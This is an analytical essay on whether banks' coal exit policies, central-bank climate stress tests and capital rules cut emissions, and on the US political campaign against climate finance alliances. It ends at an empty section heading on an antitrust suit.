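Before 2015, power stations owned by exposed companies were no more likely to close than others. After the Paris Agreement, they became 41% more likely to close in a given year for each standard deviation of exposure. A company would have one standard deviation of exposure if it had raised about a quarter of its old funding through banks that later prohibited nearly all coal finance.

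The 41% is a change over time, not the gap between exposed and unexposed plants. In the same regression, exposed plants were somewhat less likely than others to close before 2015 and about 18% more likely to close afterwards. If an unexposed plant had a 3% chance of closing in a given year, a similar exposed plant would have had a chance of about 3.5%.

Green and Vallee also found that emissions fell, using data on 396 plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia. One standard deviation more exposure to bank exits reduced a plant's yearly emissions by 8.5% of their 2014 level. Even plants that stayed open emitted less. Their emissions per unit of electricity did not change, so they probably ran for fewer hours.

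Power companies closed plants even though their new borrowing had barely fallen, which is slightly puzzling. Owners may have acted early because they expected trouble with their next big loan. The policies may also have encouraged closures by giving clients a way to keep their financing. For example, a utility that earns 35% of its revenue from coal would lose access to Barclays financing in 2025, but it can get under the 30% limit by closing a plant. Under about 30% of policies, banks also considered whether the client had a plan to move away from carbon. The banks that Kacperczyk and Peydró studied offered no such option, since high emitters that announced climate targets still lost credit.

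A utility could also get under the limit by selling the plant. Duchin and colleagues found that pollution continued after such sales. Sales could also distort Green and Vallee's closure figures, because they matched plants to their recent owners. If exposed companies had sold their healthiest plants to unexposed buyers, the exposed group would be left with the plants that were about to close. Green and Vallee cite evidence that such transfers were limited in the United States, where private, institutional and foreign owners together held 11% of coal power capacity.

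### From one gigaton to 0.62

Green and Vallee's January 2024 draft estimates that the policies prevented one gigaton (a billion tonnes) of greenhouse gas emissions from coal power stations between 2015 and 2021. They calculated that existing policies made the average plant in the world about 20% more likely to close each year. Without the policies, a plant with a 3% chance of closing this year would have had a 2.5% chance (3 divided by 1.2), and would on average have run for longer. They multiplied each plant's extra running time by its emissions and added up the results.

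The draft's figures leave out emissions from whatever replaced the lost electricity. A footnote suggests halving the figures to correct for this, because coal emits nearly twice as much per unit of electricity as the average power source.

The abstract of the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* reports an emissions reduction of 0.62 gigatons and attributes it to energy production, whereas the draft referred only to coal. The new wording suggests that the published figure is net of emissions from replacement power, though the draft's rule of thumb would have given 0.5 gigatons.

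Even the lower figure may be too high. The method compares exposed plants with unexposed ones in the same country. If an exposed plant closes and an unexposed coal plant nearby runs longer to make up the supply, both changes widen the measured gap, even though much of the coal still burns. Coal power stations emit nearly 10 gigatons a year, so 0.62 gigatons is only about 1% of what they emitted over the period, though that is still a large effect for voluntary rules at a few dozen banks.

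Green and Vallee's draft also projects that if every coal plant in the world were as exposed to banks' exit policies as the average affected plant was, emissions up to 2050 would be 54 gigatons lower than without any policies. That is 43% of the cut coal power needs to make to keep warming below 2°C. The projection assumes that Chinese state-owned utilities would respond to losing their banks as American and European utilities did, and the data provide no evidence for or against that assumption.

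### Two campaigns that failed

In mountaintop removal, miners blast away the top of a mountain to reach the coal beneath. The practice became notorious in Appalachia, and from about 2008 several banks announced limits on financing it. The environmental group NRDC complained early on, in *New Banking Policies Still Support MTR Mining*, that the first six banks' guidelines still allowed them to fund it.

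*Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) tested the policies using loans from the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry between 2000 and 2020. Banks that adopted a policy did not lend to mountaintop miners significantly less often, in smaller amounts or on harsher terms, and the policies did not reduce mountaintop coal production. Large banks, banks under media pressure and banks with branches in the affected states were somewhat more likely to cut back. Haushalter and colleagues conclude that many of the other banks wanted to improve their reputations without losing business.

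Mountaintop mining shrank for reasons other than the banks' exits. Its output fell by more than 70% between 2008 and 2016, according to official figures quoted in Wells Fargo's policy, compared with about 38% for US coal as a whole. Someone who looked only at those numbers could easily have credited the banks with the decline.

In the second case, banks did withdraw, but it made almost no difference. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which used subpoenas and the threat of penalties to press certain banks to drop legal but controversial clients. These included gun and tobacco sellers, pornographers and online casinos. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) tracked the borrowers through confidential Federal Reserve records of corporate loans above $1 million. The published study covered more than 5,600 affected firms, according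 to the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*.

The targeted banks cut their credit to small and medium-sized firms in these industries by about 10% and closed some accounts. Most of the firms then borrowed on similar terms from banks that the department had not targeted, and their total credit, investment and profits did not change. Only smaller firms that already had heavy debts ended up with less credit, and the reduction was modest. Large profitable firms increased their credit lines, apparently as a precaution.

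The case is useful because the government, not the banks, decided when lending should stop. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the government had not picked banks according to how much they lent to these industries, so the cut in credit was close to a random experiment. They don't settle what would have happened if the government had pressed every bank at once, because foreign banks and non-bank lenders might have lent instead.

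### What an effective exit needs

The chain from withdrawn capital to lower output broke at its first link in the mountaintop case and at its second in Operation Choke Point. Together with the results for coal, the two failures suggest that an exit works when:

1. The companies depend on outside debt. Coal mines and power stations cost a great deal to build, and the typical coal company in Green and Vallee's sample earned only 1.9% a year on its assets, which left little profit to spend instead.
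2. Few other lenders can replace those that leave. The banks with coal policies had supplied most of the industry's debt, while gun dealers could turn to any bank that the government had overlooked.
3. The rules are precise. A loan officer can apply a ban on clients that earn more than half their revenue from coal, but can interpret a promise to reduce exposure in almost any way. The net-zero pledges had the same weakness.
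4. Outsiders can check whether banks comply, and do so. Commercial databases record the banks behind most large loans and bonds, and the Global Coal Exit List, which the German environmental group Urgewald publishes, identifies the coal companies.
5. The assets last for decades. The owner of a power station that will need new loans in 2030 has a reason to change plans today.

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the cases differ in several ways at once. The fourth condition is not enough by itself. Anyone could have looked up loans to mountaintop miners, but mainly the banks under public scrutiny cut them.

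Coal was also a weak industry in the years that Green and Vallee studied. Shares in the largest listed US coal companies lost more than 90% of their value between 2011 and 2017. Losing some bank finance can be enough to close a power station that is barely covering its costs, whereas a profitable one would find other funding. The data stop before the 2022 surge in energy prices, so they do not show whether the policies work when coal companies are rich.

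### Coal finance worldwide

After all these exits, banks as a group finance as much coal as before. Urgewald's *Still Banking On Coal* (2026) puts their loans and bond underwriting for coal companies at $114 billion in 2022, $120 billion in 2023, $115 billion in 2024 and $118 billion in 2025. Urgewald's *A growing rift in the finance industry* (2026) breaks down the change by the banks' home countries:

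| Home of the banks | 2022, $ billion | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 69 | 75 |
| United States | 13.6 | 16.7 |
| Indonesia | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| South Korea | 0.8 | 1.75 |
| Japan | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| European Union | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| India | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Thailand | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Taiwan | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Malaysia | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The six groups of banks that cut back withdrew about $6.5 billion a year between them, and Chinese banks alone added nearly as much. But 99% of Chinese banks' coal finance goes to companies in China, so they mostly did not take over the clients that European banks dropped. The flat total is therefore compatible with Green and Vallee's finding that companies that lost their banks had trouble replacing them.

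Indonesia looks more like a case of local banks replacing foreign ones. Urgewald attributes the growth in Indonesian banks' lending partly to the country's own coal plans and partly to the departure of foreign banks that would no longer fund new projects. But the increase was less than $1 billion a year.

Policies do not explain all the cuts either. Many Thai banks reduced their coal finance without a policy. Only two of India's top 30 banks have an explicit policy to exclude or phase out coal, and Urgewald thinks coal finance there probably fell because investment in solar and wind has overtaken investment in new coal.

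The yearly totals are also rough. A year earlier, BankTrack had published Urgewald's figures as $132 billion for 2022, $123 billion for 2023 and $130 billion for 2024. Those figures fall between 2022 and 2023, while the newer ones rise, so small year-to-year changes are unreliable.

Banks can easily drop voluntary rules. Two American banks, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, dropped their coal restrictions, according to a campaigner quoted by Urgewald, and their yearly coal finance grew by 62% and 45% respectively between 2022 and 2025. Barclays increased its coal finance by 34%, to $1.6 billion, despite having had one of the strictest policies in Green and Vallee's data. Revenue-based limits leave some room for such increases, because a large power company that earns a quarter of its revenue from coal could still borrow from Barclays in 2025.

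Most policies also leave out metallurgical coal, the kind used to make steel. Between 2022 and 2024, banks provided nearly $22 billion to companies developing new metallurgical coal mines, according to Urgewald's *Metallurgical Coal Flush with Nearly $22 Billion from Banks* (2025).

Bank money has become scarcer, but some coal companies that complain about this still plan to expand. Kevin Ball, the chief financial officer of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that the company was "really well supported" by its banks, but in 2023 he called it "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to raise outside money. Yet Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026) ranks Whitehaven as the second-largest developer of thermal coal mines in Australia, with plans for another 19 million tonnes a year.

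Worldwide, companies announced 257 new coal projects over the past year, while 76 were shelved or cancelled in 2025. Many of the new projects will never open, but Chinese companies account for 70% of planned coal power capacity and Indian companies for another 18%. Only one Chinese financial institution restricts finance for coal inside China. Bank exits therefore have little effect at present in China and India, the two countries that will decide how much coal the world burns, though they can speed up the closure of old power stations in Europe and America and probably stop some new ones in countries that rely on foreign lenders.

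## The central banks' climate network and climate stress tests

When one bank stops financing coal, its clients can borrow elsewhere, and the bank can later reverse its decision. A banking supervisor can set one rule for every bank in its country and penalise any bank that breaks it, which would make it much harder for clients to replace the lost financing. Central banks and supervisors have worked together on climate change since 2017, but they have mostly relied on research, guidance, and stress tests that do not change how much capital a bank must hold.

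Much of this caution comes from the law. Central banks must by law keep prices stable, and supervisors must keep banks safe. Neither duty includes shrinking an industry. A supervisor who wants a bank to lend less to a coal company therefore has to argue that the loans endanger the bank. That argument fails if the company is likely to repay, however much it pollutes.

Officials justified their guidance, stress tests and penalties on these grounds, though some hoped for a wider effect. In 2019 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, wrote of a possible virtuous circle in which "the financial sector amplifies the positive impact of new climate policies" (quoted in Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2026, *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*). Even in this account, governments make the policies and banks only strengthen their effect.

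### A network with no power over its members

Eight central banks and supervisors, including those of France, Germany, England, China and Mexico, launched the NGFS at a climate summit in Paris in December 2017. It had 34 members by April 2019 (Fortune, 2019) and 116 by June 2022 (Climate Bonds Initiative, *Climate change impacts central banks’ core mandates of financial stability*). US agencies have since left, but *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats* (De Meulemeester, 2026) still describes a coalition of 150 central banks.

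The network publishes climate scenarios and advice, which members can ignore. The foreword to the NGFS's *Enhancing market transparency in green and transition finance* describes the network as a knowledge hub and a platform for exchanging views. In its first recommendations, in 2019, the network urged supervisors to make banks report their exposure to climate change, and central banks to steer their own funds towards sustainable investments.

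Fischer, Rapp and Zahner (2024) point out in *Central banks sowing the seeds for a green financial sector?* that a central bank can join the network without changing its mandate or taking any concrete action. That makes membership hard for a government to challenge. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank and a founding member, still gives the network the ambitious purpose of redirecting global financial flows towards low-carbon growth.

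Fischer and colleagues also studied which central banks joined the network and when. Central banks in rich countries joined first, and those with more legal independence were more likely to join. When inflation was one standard deviation further from its trend, a central bank was about 75% less likely to join that year. The researchers conclude that central bankers rank the climate below inflation and growth, which seems right and is what their mandates require.

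### Share prices when central banks joined

A promise with no obligations can move share prices if investors expect obligations to follow. Fischer and colleagues looked for this effect around 17 announcements of new members between 2018 and 2023. They tracked clean energy and fossil fuel companies through exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and measured abnormal returns from the day before each announcement to three days after. They then tested whether returns were higher when new members' countries made up more of the world economy.

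Each time central banks representing another 1% of world GDP joined the network, clean energy shares gained about 0.26%, and about 0.35% relative to fossil fuel shares. By this estimate, the US Federal Reserve's entry in December 2020 alone would have lifted clean energy shares by 8.4% relative to fossil fuel shares, more than twice the effect of the Paris Agreement.

An effect that large is hard to believe, because the Federal Reserve had not committed to anything. The average announcement added 3.5% of world GDP to the network, while the Federal Reserve's added about 24%. The estimate depends on variation in the size of the announcements, and this one event accounts for roughly 70% of that variation. In the same week, Congress was negotiating a spending bill that extended tax credits for wind and solar power. Across all 17 announcements, clean energy shares outperformed fossil fuel shares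 by an average of 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The study does not establish any cost to fossil fuel firms, because it never tests their shares separately. Subtracting one estimate from the other implies that fossil fuel shares fell by about 0.09% for each 1% of world GDP that joined the network, or about 2% for the Federal Reserve's entry. The study publishes no margin of error for that figure, and with 17 events the margin would be wide.

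In a later version of the paper, Fischer and colleagues report that after the announcements companies issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and that the increase lasted. Conesa Martinez (2025), in *The Impact of Central Bank Communication on Sustainable Finance Instruments*, similarly found more green bonds where central banks talked more about the climate. These results do not measure the cost of capital for coal or oil.

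### From a carbon price to a bank's losses

The network's scenarios have probably had more influence than its membership list, because supervisors built their stress tests on them. In an ordinary stress test, supervisors check whether a bank could survive a severe recession over three to five years. A climate stress test follows a longer chain, from climate policy to unpaid loans:

1. Modellers choose a climate outcome, such as net zero by 2050, and calculate the path of carbon prices that would bring it about. The carbon price stands in for every climate policy, including bans and technical standards.
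2. An economic model converts the carbon price into changes in costs and sales for each sector.
3. Banks or supervisors apply those changes to the accounts of individual borrowers.
4. A credit model converts the weaker accounts into a higher probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to repay in a given year.
5. The bank multiplies this probability by the size of the loan and by the share of it that the bank could not recover.

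Take a cement maker that emits 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns €30 million a year. If the carbon price rises by €50 a tonne, the company's costs rise by €25 million. It passes €15 million on to customers and absorbs the rest, so its earnings fall by a third. Suppose the bank's model then doubles the company's yearly probability of default from 1% to 2%. On a loan of €50 million, of which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the expected loss rises from €225,000 to €450,000 a year. To cover the difference, the bank would have to raise the loan's interest rate by 45 basis points.

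The bank would probably charge less than that, because the scenario may not happen and the NGFS attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. A bank that sees a one in five chance of the higher carbon price would add only 9 basis points. It might add nothing if the loan is due before the price is likely to rise.

The scenarios differ mainly in timing. In an orderly transition, the carbon price starts rising early and steadily. In a disorderly one, governments delay and then raise it abruptly, which gives companies less time to adapt and causes larger losses. If governments do little, banks avoid most transition losses but face more damage from floods, droughts and heat.

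Emissions are an imperfect guide to the losses a carbon price would cause. De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, note that some heavy emitters can pass on their costs, sell products that customers cannot easily replace, or adopt new technology quickly.

The damage estimates have had the most serious problems. In November 2024 the NGFS adopted figures based on a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published in *Nature* that April. The study projected that climate change would make world income 19% lower by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. Other researchers then showed that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan had distorted the results, and that the study had understated its uncertainty. The three researchers' revised estimate was a 17% loss, but they retracted the paper in December 2025 because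 the changes were too substantial for a correction.

The retraction weakens the NGFS's estimate of what inaction would cost. It does not affect the European stress tests of 2020 to 2022, which supervisors ran before the study appeared.

### Three exercises without capital requirements

The French supervisor, the ACPR, ran a pilot from July 2020 to April 2021. Nine banking groups holding 85% of the French banking system's assets took part, along with insurers. Participants estimated their losses under three carbon price scenarios that ran to 2050, with separate figures for 55 sectors. They had to keep their balance sheets fixed until 2025 but could then assume that they moved their lending elsewhere, which showed supervisors how they planned to respond. Physical damage received less attention because banks often did not know where their clients' factories were.

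No bank could fail the pilot, and the ACPR published no results for individual banks. Participation was officially voluntary, but people in the policy community told Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues that the nine banks effectively had no choice (*Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy*, 2024).

The Bank of England ran its own exercise between June 2021 and May 2022, with seven large banks and building societies and a group of insurers. Its three 30-year scenarios assumed early climate action, late action and no further action. The Bank estimated that if the firms did not respond effectively, climate risks would reduce their annual profits by an average of 10% to 15%. It did not use the results to set capital requirements.

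The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a climate stress test on them in 2022. Mazars' *Results of the ECB 2022 climate risk stress test* reports that 104 banks took part. They answered a questionnaire about their methods and supplied data on their high-emitting clients, and 41 of them also projected their own losses. De Bandt and colleagues put those projected losses at about €70 billion across the short-term scenarios. Many banks' models covered only some of the ways climate change could hurt them, so the total reflects the limits of the models as much as the risk.

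The ECB used the results only qualitatively in its yearly review of each bank. Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking* reported that the results would have no direct impact on that year's capital guidance. A bank with large projected losses therefore did not have to raise capital in response. But it had learned more about its borrowers and knew that the supervisor was watching.

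### What tested banks did with their lending

Researchers have tested whether information and scrutiny alone changed banks' behaviour, and their main results conflict. Fuchs and colleagues studied 1,673 syndicated loans to French companies from 2015 to 2023. They found that after the French pilot began, participating banks increased their loan volumes to high emitters by 38% and charged them about 16 basis points more, relative to lower emitters and to banks outside the pilot.

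The researchers suggest that the pilot led banks to look further ahead, and that banks decided to help polluting clients adapt instead of dropping them. Some evidence supports this. The extra lending was in loans of more than three years, and participants became 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to give a high emitter a green loan, when only about 10% of all the loans were green. In transcripts of 2,322 conference calls, participants also became more likely to mention discussing transition risk with borrowers.

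High emitters that borrowed from participating banks became 49 percentage points more likely to set an emissions target, and their ESG scores rose by 12 points. They also used more renewable energy, but the growth of their emissions did not slow detectably. Kacperczyk and Peydró similarly found better scores without deeper emission cuts among companies that had lost credit.

The pilot may not have caused the extra lending. The pilot started during the pandemic, when the French state was guaranteeing bank loans and large companies were relying on their home banks. Fuchs and colleagues adjust for conditions in each industry and year, but this does not account for a tendency of big French banks to support big French companies in a crisis. Their main measure of emissions is total tonnes, so many of the high emitters are simply large companies. When they divided emissions by the company's assets,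 the increase in lending fell from 38% to 17%.

Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco (2025), in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, found the opposite after the ECB's test. Records of individual loans in the euro area showed that participating banks reduced credit to high-emitting industries relative to banks outside the test. Smaller borrowers were affected most, and only the banks that had performed best in the test made significant cuts.

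De Bandt and colleagues looked mainly at loan prices. They used 2.2 million new loans from the euro-area credit register to compare the large banks the ECB had tested with smaller ones it had not. Banks generally charge more as a borrower's carbon intensity rises, and the study measures whether this increase became steeper at the tested banks after October 2021, when the ECB sent them its detailed method.

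On average it hardly changed. The published coefficient works out at about 1 basis point for a rise of one standard deviation in carbon intensity, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to +13. That is imprecise enough to hide a modest increase. De Bandt and colleagues then separated continuing clients from those that had just arrived or were about to leave:

- Tested banks did not change what they charged a continuing client for its carbon intensity.
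- They charged new borrowers about 10 basis points more for each standard deviation of carbon intensity.
- The gradient among existing clients became flatter, which the researchers interpret as a shift of new loans towards cleaner clients.

The last two effects nearly cancel out in the average, and neither estimate is very reliable. A standard deviation in the study is about an eightfold difference in carbon intensity, and on that scale the main coefficients imply an effect closer to 20 basis points than 10 for new borrowers. When the researchers accounted for the earlier French pilot, the effect on arriving and departing clients shrank by nearly three-quarters and the shift among existing clients disappeared.

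The share of new loans at tested banks that went to the most carbon-intensive tenth of borrowers fell from 9% to 2.5%. But the calculation does not subtract the change at untested banks over the same period. The researchers also estimate carbon intensity by dividing emissions by sales. Prices soared in 2022, which raised sales and made many companies look cleaner than a year earlier, so some borrowers may have left the top tenth without cutting emissions.

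### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each team compared.

| | Fuchs and colleagues | Gschossmann and colleagues | de Bandt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | French pilot, 2020–21 | ECB test, 2022 | ECB test, 2022 |
| Loans | Large syndicated loans to French companies | Individual loans in the euro area | New loans to euro-area companies, mostly small |
| Comparison banks | French and foreign banks outside the pilot | Banks outside the test | Smaller banks outside the test |
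| Measure of brown | Company's total emissions | Industry's emissions | Estimated emissions per euro of sales |
| Main outcome | Amount and price | Amount | Price |

Borrower size probably explains a good deal. The average loan in the French study was about $600 million, and a bank that refuses a client of that size risks losing far more other business than if it refuses a small metalworking firm. It could therefore lend more to a large steelmaker while lending less to small polluters, which fits the finding that smaller borrowers suffered most. Allman and colleagues likewise found that banks protected established clients and cut lending to new ones.

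The two ECB studies conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly measures how much banks lend and the other mainly measures the price of loans. Credit to brown industries can fall because banks refuse some loans, while the average price of the loans they still make hardly changes.

The choice of comparison banks also matters, because comparing large banks with small ones picks up some influences other than the stress test. The ECB was pressing large banks on climate risk in other ways at the time, with individual feedback letters in September 2021 and deadlines that ran to the end of 2024. Many large banks had also just joined the NZBA. Their pledges are unlikely to explain a cut in credit, though, since Sastry and colleagues used the same credit register and found no effect from joining.

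The studies' "after" periods also differ. The French study's begins in the pandemic, while the ECB studies' covers the energy crisis. The large French banks had completed their national pilot by October 2021, so de Bandt and colleagues' "before" period includes banks that had already learned from a stress test. Foreign banks in the French study's comparison group later took the ECB's test, but leaving out 2022 and 2023 did not change that study's results much.

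A fourth study helps to reconcile these results. Bischof and colleagues followed the 230 largest listed European banks and more than 66,000 of their borrowers from 2017 to 2022. Of these banks, 55 took part in a climate stress test. On average, the tests had no effect on lending. But at tested banks that had greatly expanded what they published about climate risk, the riskiest clients lost long-term loans and grew more slowly. The other tested banks, by contrast, held more long-term loans.

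Together with Gschossmann and colleagues' result for the best performers, this suggests that a stress test mainly affects banks that already take climate risk seriously, while less committed banks take over some of the business. A supervisor could in principle stop this substitution, but these exercises left banks free to respond as they liked.

The price effects are small in any case. The Sustainable Finance Lab (SFL) in the Netherlands reports findings by Altavilla and colleagues that euro-area banks charged high emitters 4 to 10 basis points more than other companies and gave a discount of 16 basis points to those with credible plans to cut emissions. Even an extra 16 basis points on the company's loans would reduce the value of the earlier example project by only about 0.5.

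### Penalties, bond purchases and collateral

The ECB has gone furthest in enforcing its guidance. In 2020 it published a guide to how banks should manage climate and environmental risk, and in 2022 it found serious gaps in banks' practices and set each bank deadlines. It can impose a penalty on a bank that misses a deadline of up to 5% of the bank's average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. In November 2025 it imposed a penalty of €187,650 on Abanca, a Spanish bank, for failing to assess its climate risks on time.

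The penalty is trivial for a bank of that size, though the threat of a larger one may make other banks take the rules more seriously. More importantly, the ECB penalised the bank for managing risk poorly, not for lending to polluters. A bank can lend more to coal companies and still comply with the rules if it has studied the loans carefully and concluded that the borrowers will repay.

Central banks can also invest. When they bought company bonds to support the economy, they usually bought them in proportion to the market, a practice called market neutrality. Critics argue that this favours polluters. Oil companies and utilities borrow heavily, so a buyer that copies the market ends up with many of their bonds.

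The Bank of England began to tilt its purchases towards cleaner companies in November 2021, and the ECB did so in October 2022. But a central bank can tilt its purchases only while it is buying bonds, and both banks cut back their buying as inflation returned. The Bank of England decided in February 2022 to sell all its company bonds. The ECB stopped replacing maturing bonds in its main programme in July 2023, nine months after its tilt began. These decisions quickly bore out Fischer and colleagues' finding that climate policy comes second to inflation.

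Rules on collateral last longer, because banks borrow from the central bank in good times and bad. They hand over bonds as security, and it lends them somewhat less than the bonds are worth. In July 2025 the ECB announced a "climate factor", planned for the second half of 2026, which would further reduce the amount it lends against the bonds of companies exposed to transition risk. If a bond worth 100 secures a loan of 88 instead of 90, banks have slightly less reason to own it, and the company may have to offer a little more interest. The ECB says it wants to protect itself against a fall in the value of the bonds.

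In a January 2026 report, the NGFS (2026) covers less familiar tools, such as factoring climate into reserve requirements, the money that banks must keep at the central bank. The NGFS warns of difficult trade-offs and recommends considering these tools mainly where a central bank has a mandate to support its government's climate policy. The network has renamed its Net Zero workstream, which its website now lists as Central Bank Operations.

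### Higher capital requirements for brown loans

Some campaigners and economists want supervisors to make banks hold more capital against loans to polluters. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) describes an updated guide for central banks whose proposals include capital buffers. The timing is politically bad for such proposals. *World Bank, IMF sideline climate at Bangkok meetings* (Walker and Costa, 2026) reports that the World Bank and the IMF barely mentioned the climate at their annual meetings in October 2026.

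A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has retained, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Capital costs the bank more than deposits. Suppose shareholders want 10% a year and depositors 3%. A loan of 100 funded with 10 of capital and 90 of deposits costs the bank 3.7 a year. If a supervisor doubles the capital requirement to 20, the loan costs 4.4, and the bank has to charge 70 basis points more to give shareholders the same return. The true increase would be smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return.

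Even the full 70 basis points would not stop the earlier example project. The company's cost of capital would rise to 7.28%, and the project would be worth 103.7. The increase is still several times larger than any price effect in the stress test studies.

According to Fuchs and colleagues' summary, Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp argue in a 2022 paper that capital requirements can protect banks from transition risk, but that a carbon tax is better at reducing emissions. They also argue that a surcharge on brown loans may crowd out green ones.

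For example, suppose a bank has 20 of capital. It can make a brown loan of 100 for a profit of 2 and a green loan of 100 for a profit of 1. Each loan requires 10 of capital, so the bank makes both. The supervisor then raises the requirement for the brown loan to 15. The brown loan now earns 0.13 per unit of capital and the green loan 0.10, so the bank still makes the brown loan first. That leaves 5 of capital, enough for a green loan of 50. The higher requirement has halved green lending and left brown lending unchanged.

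The bank would prefer the green loan only if the requirement for the brown loan rose above 20, more than double its original level. A supervisor would struggle to defend that as a measure of risk if the brown borrower is likely to repay. A profitable polluter that loses its bank loan can also often sell bonds instead. The surcharge does make the bank safer, because the bank has more capital to absorb a loss on the brown loan, and the supervisor is legally responsible for the bank's safety.

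Brazil already has environmental capital requirements. De Bandt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega, which found that large banks reduced credit to environmentally exposed sectors and smaller banks made up part of the shortfall. Output and emissions in those sectors did not change significantly.

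## The campaign against climate finance and the end of the alliances

In 2021, American states that depend on oil, gas and coal began to withdraw public business from banks and investors that they accused of shunning fossil fuels. Attorneys general, congressional committees and later the Trump administration followed with investigations, lawsuits and new instructions to bank supervisors. By the end of October 2025 the alliances of insurers and banks had closed, and the asset managers' alliance had dropped its main commitment. Banks' fossil fuel finance rose in 2025, but it had risen faster in 2024, when nearly all the large banks were still members of their alliance.

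### State blacklists

Texas passed the best-known law, Senate Bill 13 (SB 13), in 2021. Under it, the state comptroller (Texas's chief financial officer) lists the financial firms that, in the comptroller's judgement, "boycott energy companies". Fenwick's *Strike Two for Texas* (2026) describes two main provisions. Certain state investment funds must sell their holdings in listed firms, unless selling would probably lose money or take the fund too far from its benchmark. Public bodies must also avoid contracts with boycotters, so a bank that wants to sell bonds for a Texas city must first certify that it does not boycott energy companies.

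Under Texas's anti-boycott law, whether a firm counts as a boycotter depends on its motive. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026), the definition covers "taking any action" meant to penalise or harm energy companies or limit dealings with them, except for an "ordinary business purpose". If two banks turned down the same oil company, one because it expected a loss and the other to meet a climate pledge, only the second would be boycotting.

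The comptroller's first list, in August 2022, named ten firms. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was the only American one. In March 2024 the fund that supports Texas's public schools withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, less than 0.1% of the money the firm managed. Financially, this penalty was about as weak as a university's sale of its oil shares. But BlackRock also had future business in Texas to protect, and it faced opponents in other states and in Congress. It left the asset managers' climate alliance in January 2025, and the comptroller took it off the list that summer. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that by May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive was appearing with the Texas governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians and other tradespeople.

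The American Sustainable Business Council challenged SB 13 in court in 2024. It relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and due process, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (2026). On 4 February 2026 a federal district court agreed that the law was overbroad and vague, and barred the state from enforcing it. A law is overbroad if it restricts a good deal of protected speech along with conduct that a state may regulate, and vague if people can't tell what it forbids. The law's phrase "any action" is open to both objections because it could cover membership of a climate alliance or a speech against oil drilling.

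Texas appealed, and on 29 May 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit allowed it to enforce SB 13 until the case is decided (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, 2026). The order is one sentence long, but one of the three judges, James Ho, added an opinion arguing that the law controls how Texas spends and invests its money, not what anyone says. He wrote that an investment decision is not speech because observers cannot tell what it expresses unless the investor explains it. He compared the law with state laws against boycotts of Israel, one of which another appeals court has upheld.

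That reasoning is persuasive for a firm that simply refuses to deal with oil companies, but less so for the phrase "any action", which Ho did not discuss. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) reports that the other two judges joined the order but not the opinion. Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG “Boycott Law”* (2026) notes that the court has not yet ruled on the law itself. The attorney general's office announced on 3 June that it would resume enforcement, so banks have to comply with SB 13 during the appeal.

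### Investigations and "fair access"

Attorneys general can demand a company's documents before they sue, so an investigation costs a bank money and takes up its attention even if it never reaches court. In October 2022, 19 of them demanded documents about the NZBA from the six largest US banks. In May 2023, 23 attorneys general wrote to the members of the insurers' alliance to warn them about antitrust law. The clearest direct link between the state laws and the exits is in Texas, where the attorney general began to review whether NZBA members counted as boycotters under SB 13, and closed the reviews of Wells Fargo and other US banks after they had left the alliance.

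Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry in December 2022. They demanded documents from asset managers and the non-profit groups that organised investors, and in June 2024 published a report accusing these organisations of forming a "climate cartel". The committee's Democrats replied that the antitrust theory was baseless and that investors were trying to protect their clients' money from climate risk. A congressional committee can publish internal emails that lawyers can use in other cases, though it cannot convict or fine anyone.

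The federal government's "fair access" policy goes further than any of this, because it applies even to a bank that acts alone. In January 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, approved a rule that would have required large banks to judge customers individually on measurable financial risk rather than exclude whole industries. The agency shelved the rule two weeks later, after President Biden took office.

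President Trump revived the idea in August 2025 with an executive order against "debanking". It instructed supervisors to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business activities, and to consider penalties. In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. It listed coal mining, oil and gas exploration, firearms and tobacco among the industries that the banks had restricted.

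The policy is almost the reverse of Operation Choke Point, in which officials pressed banks to drop certain clients. It could be just as short-lived, because a later president can cancel an executive order. A bank that writes a ten-year coal policy has to consider that, within those ten years, it may face both supervisors who want it to drop clients and supervisors who want it to keep them.

### The antitrust suit over coal

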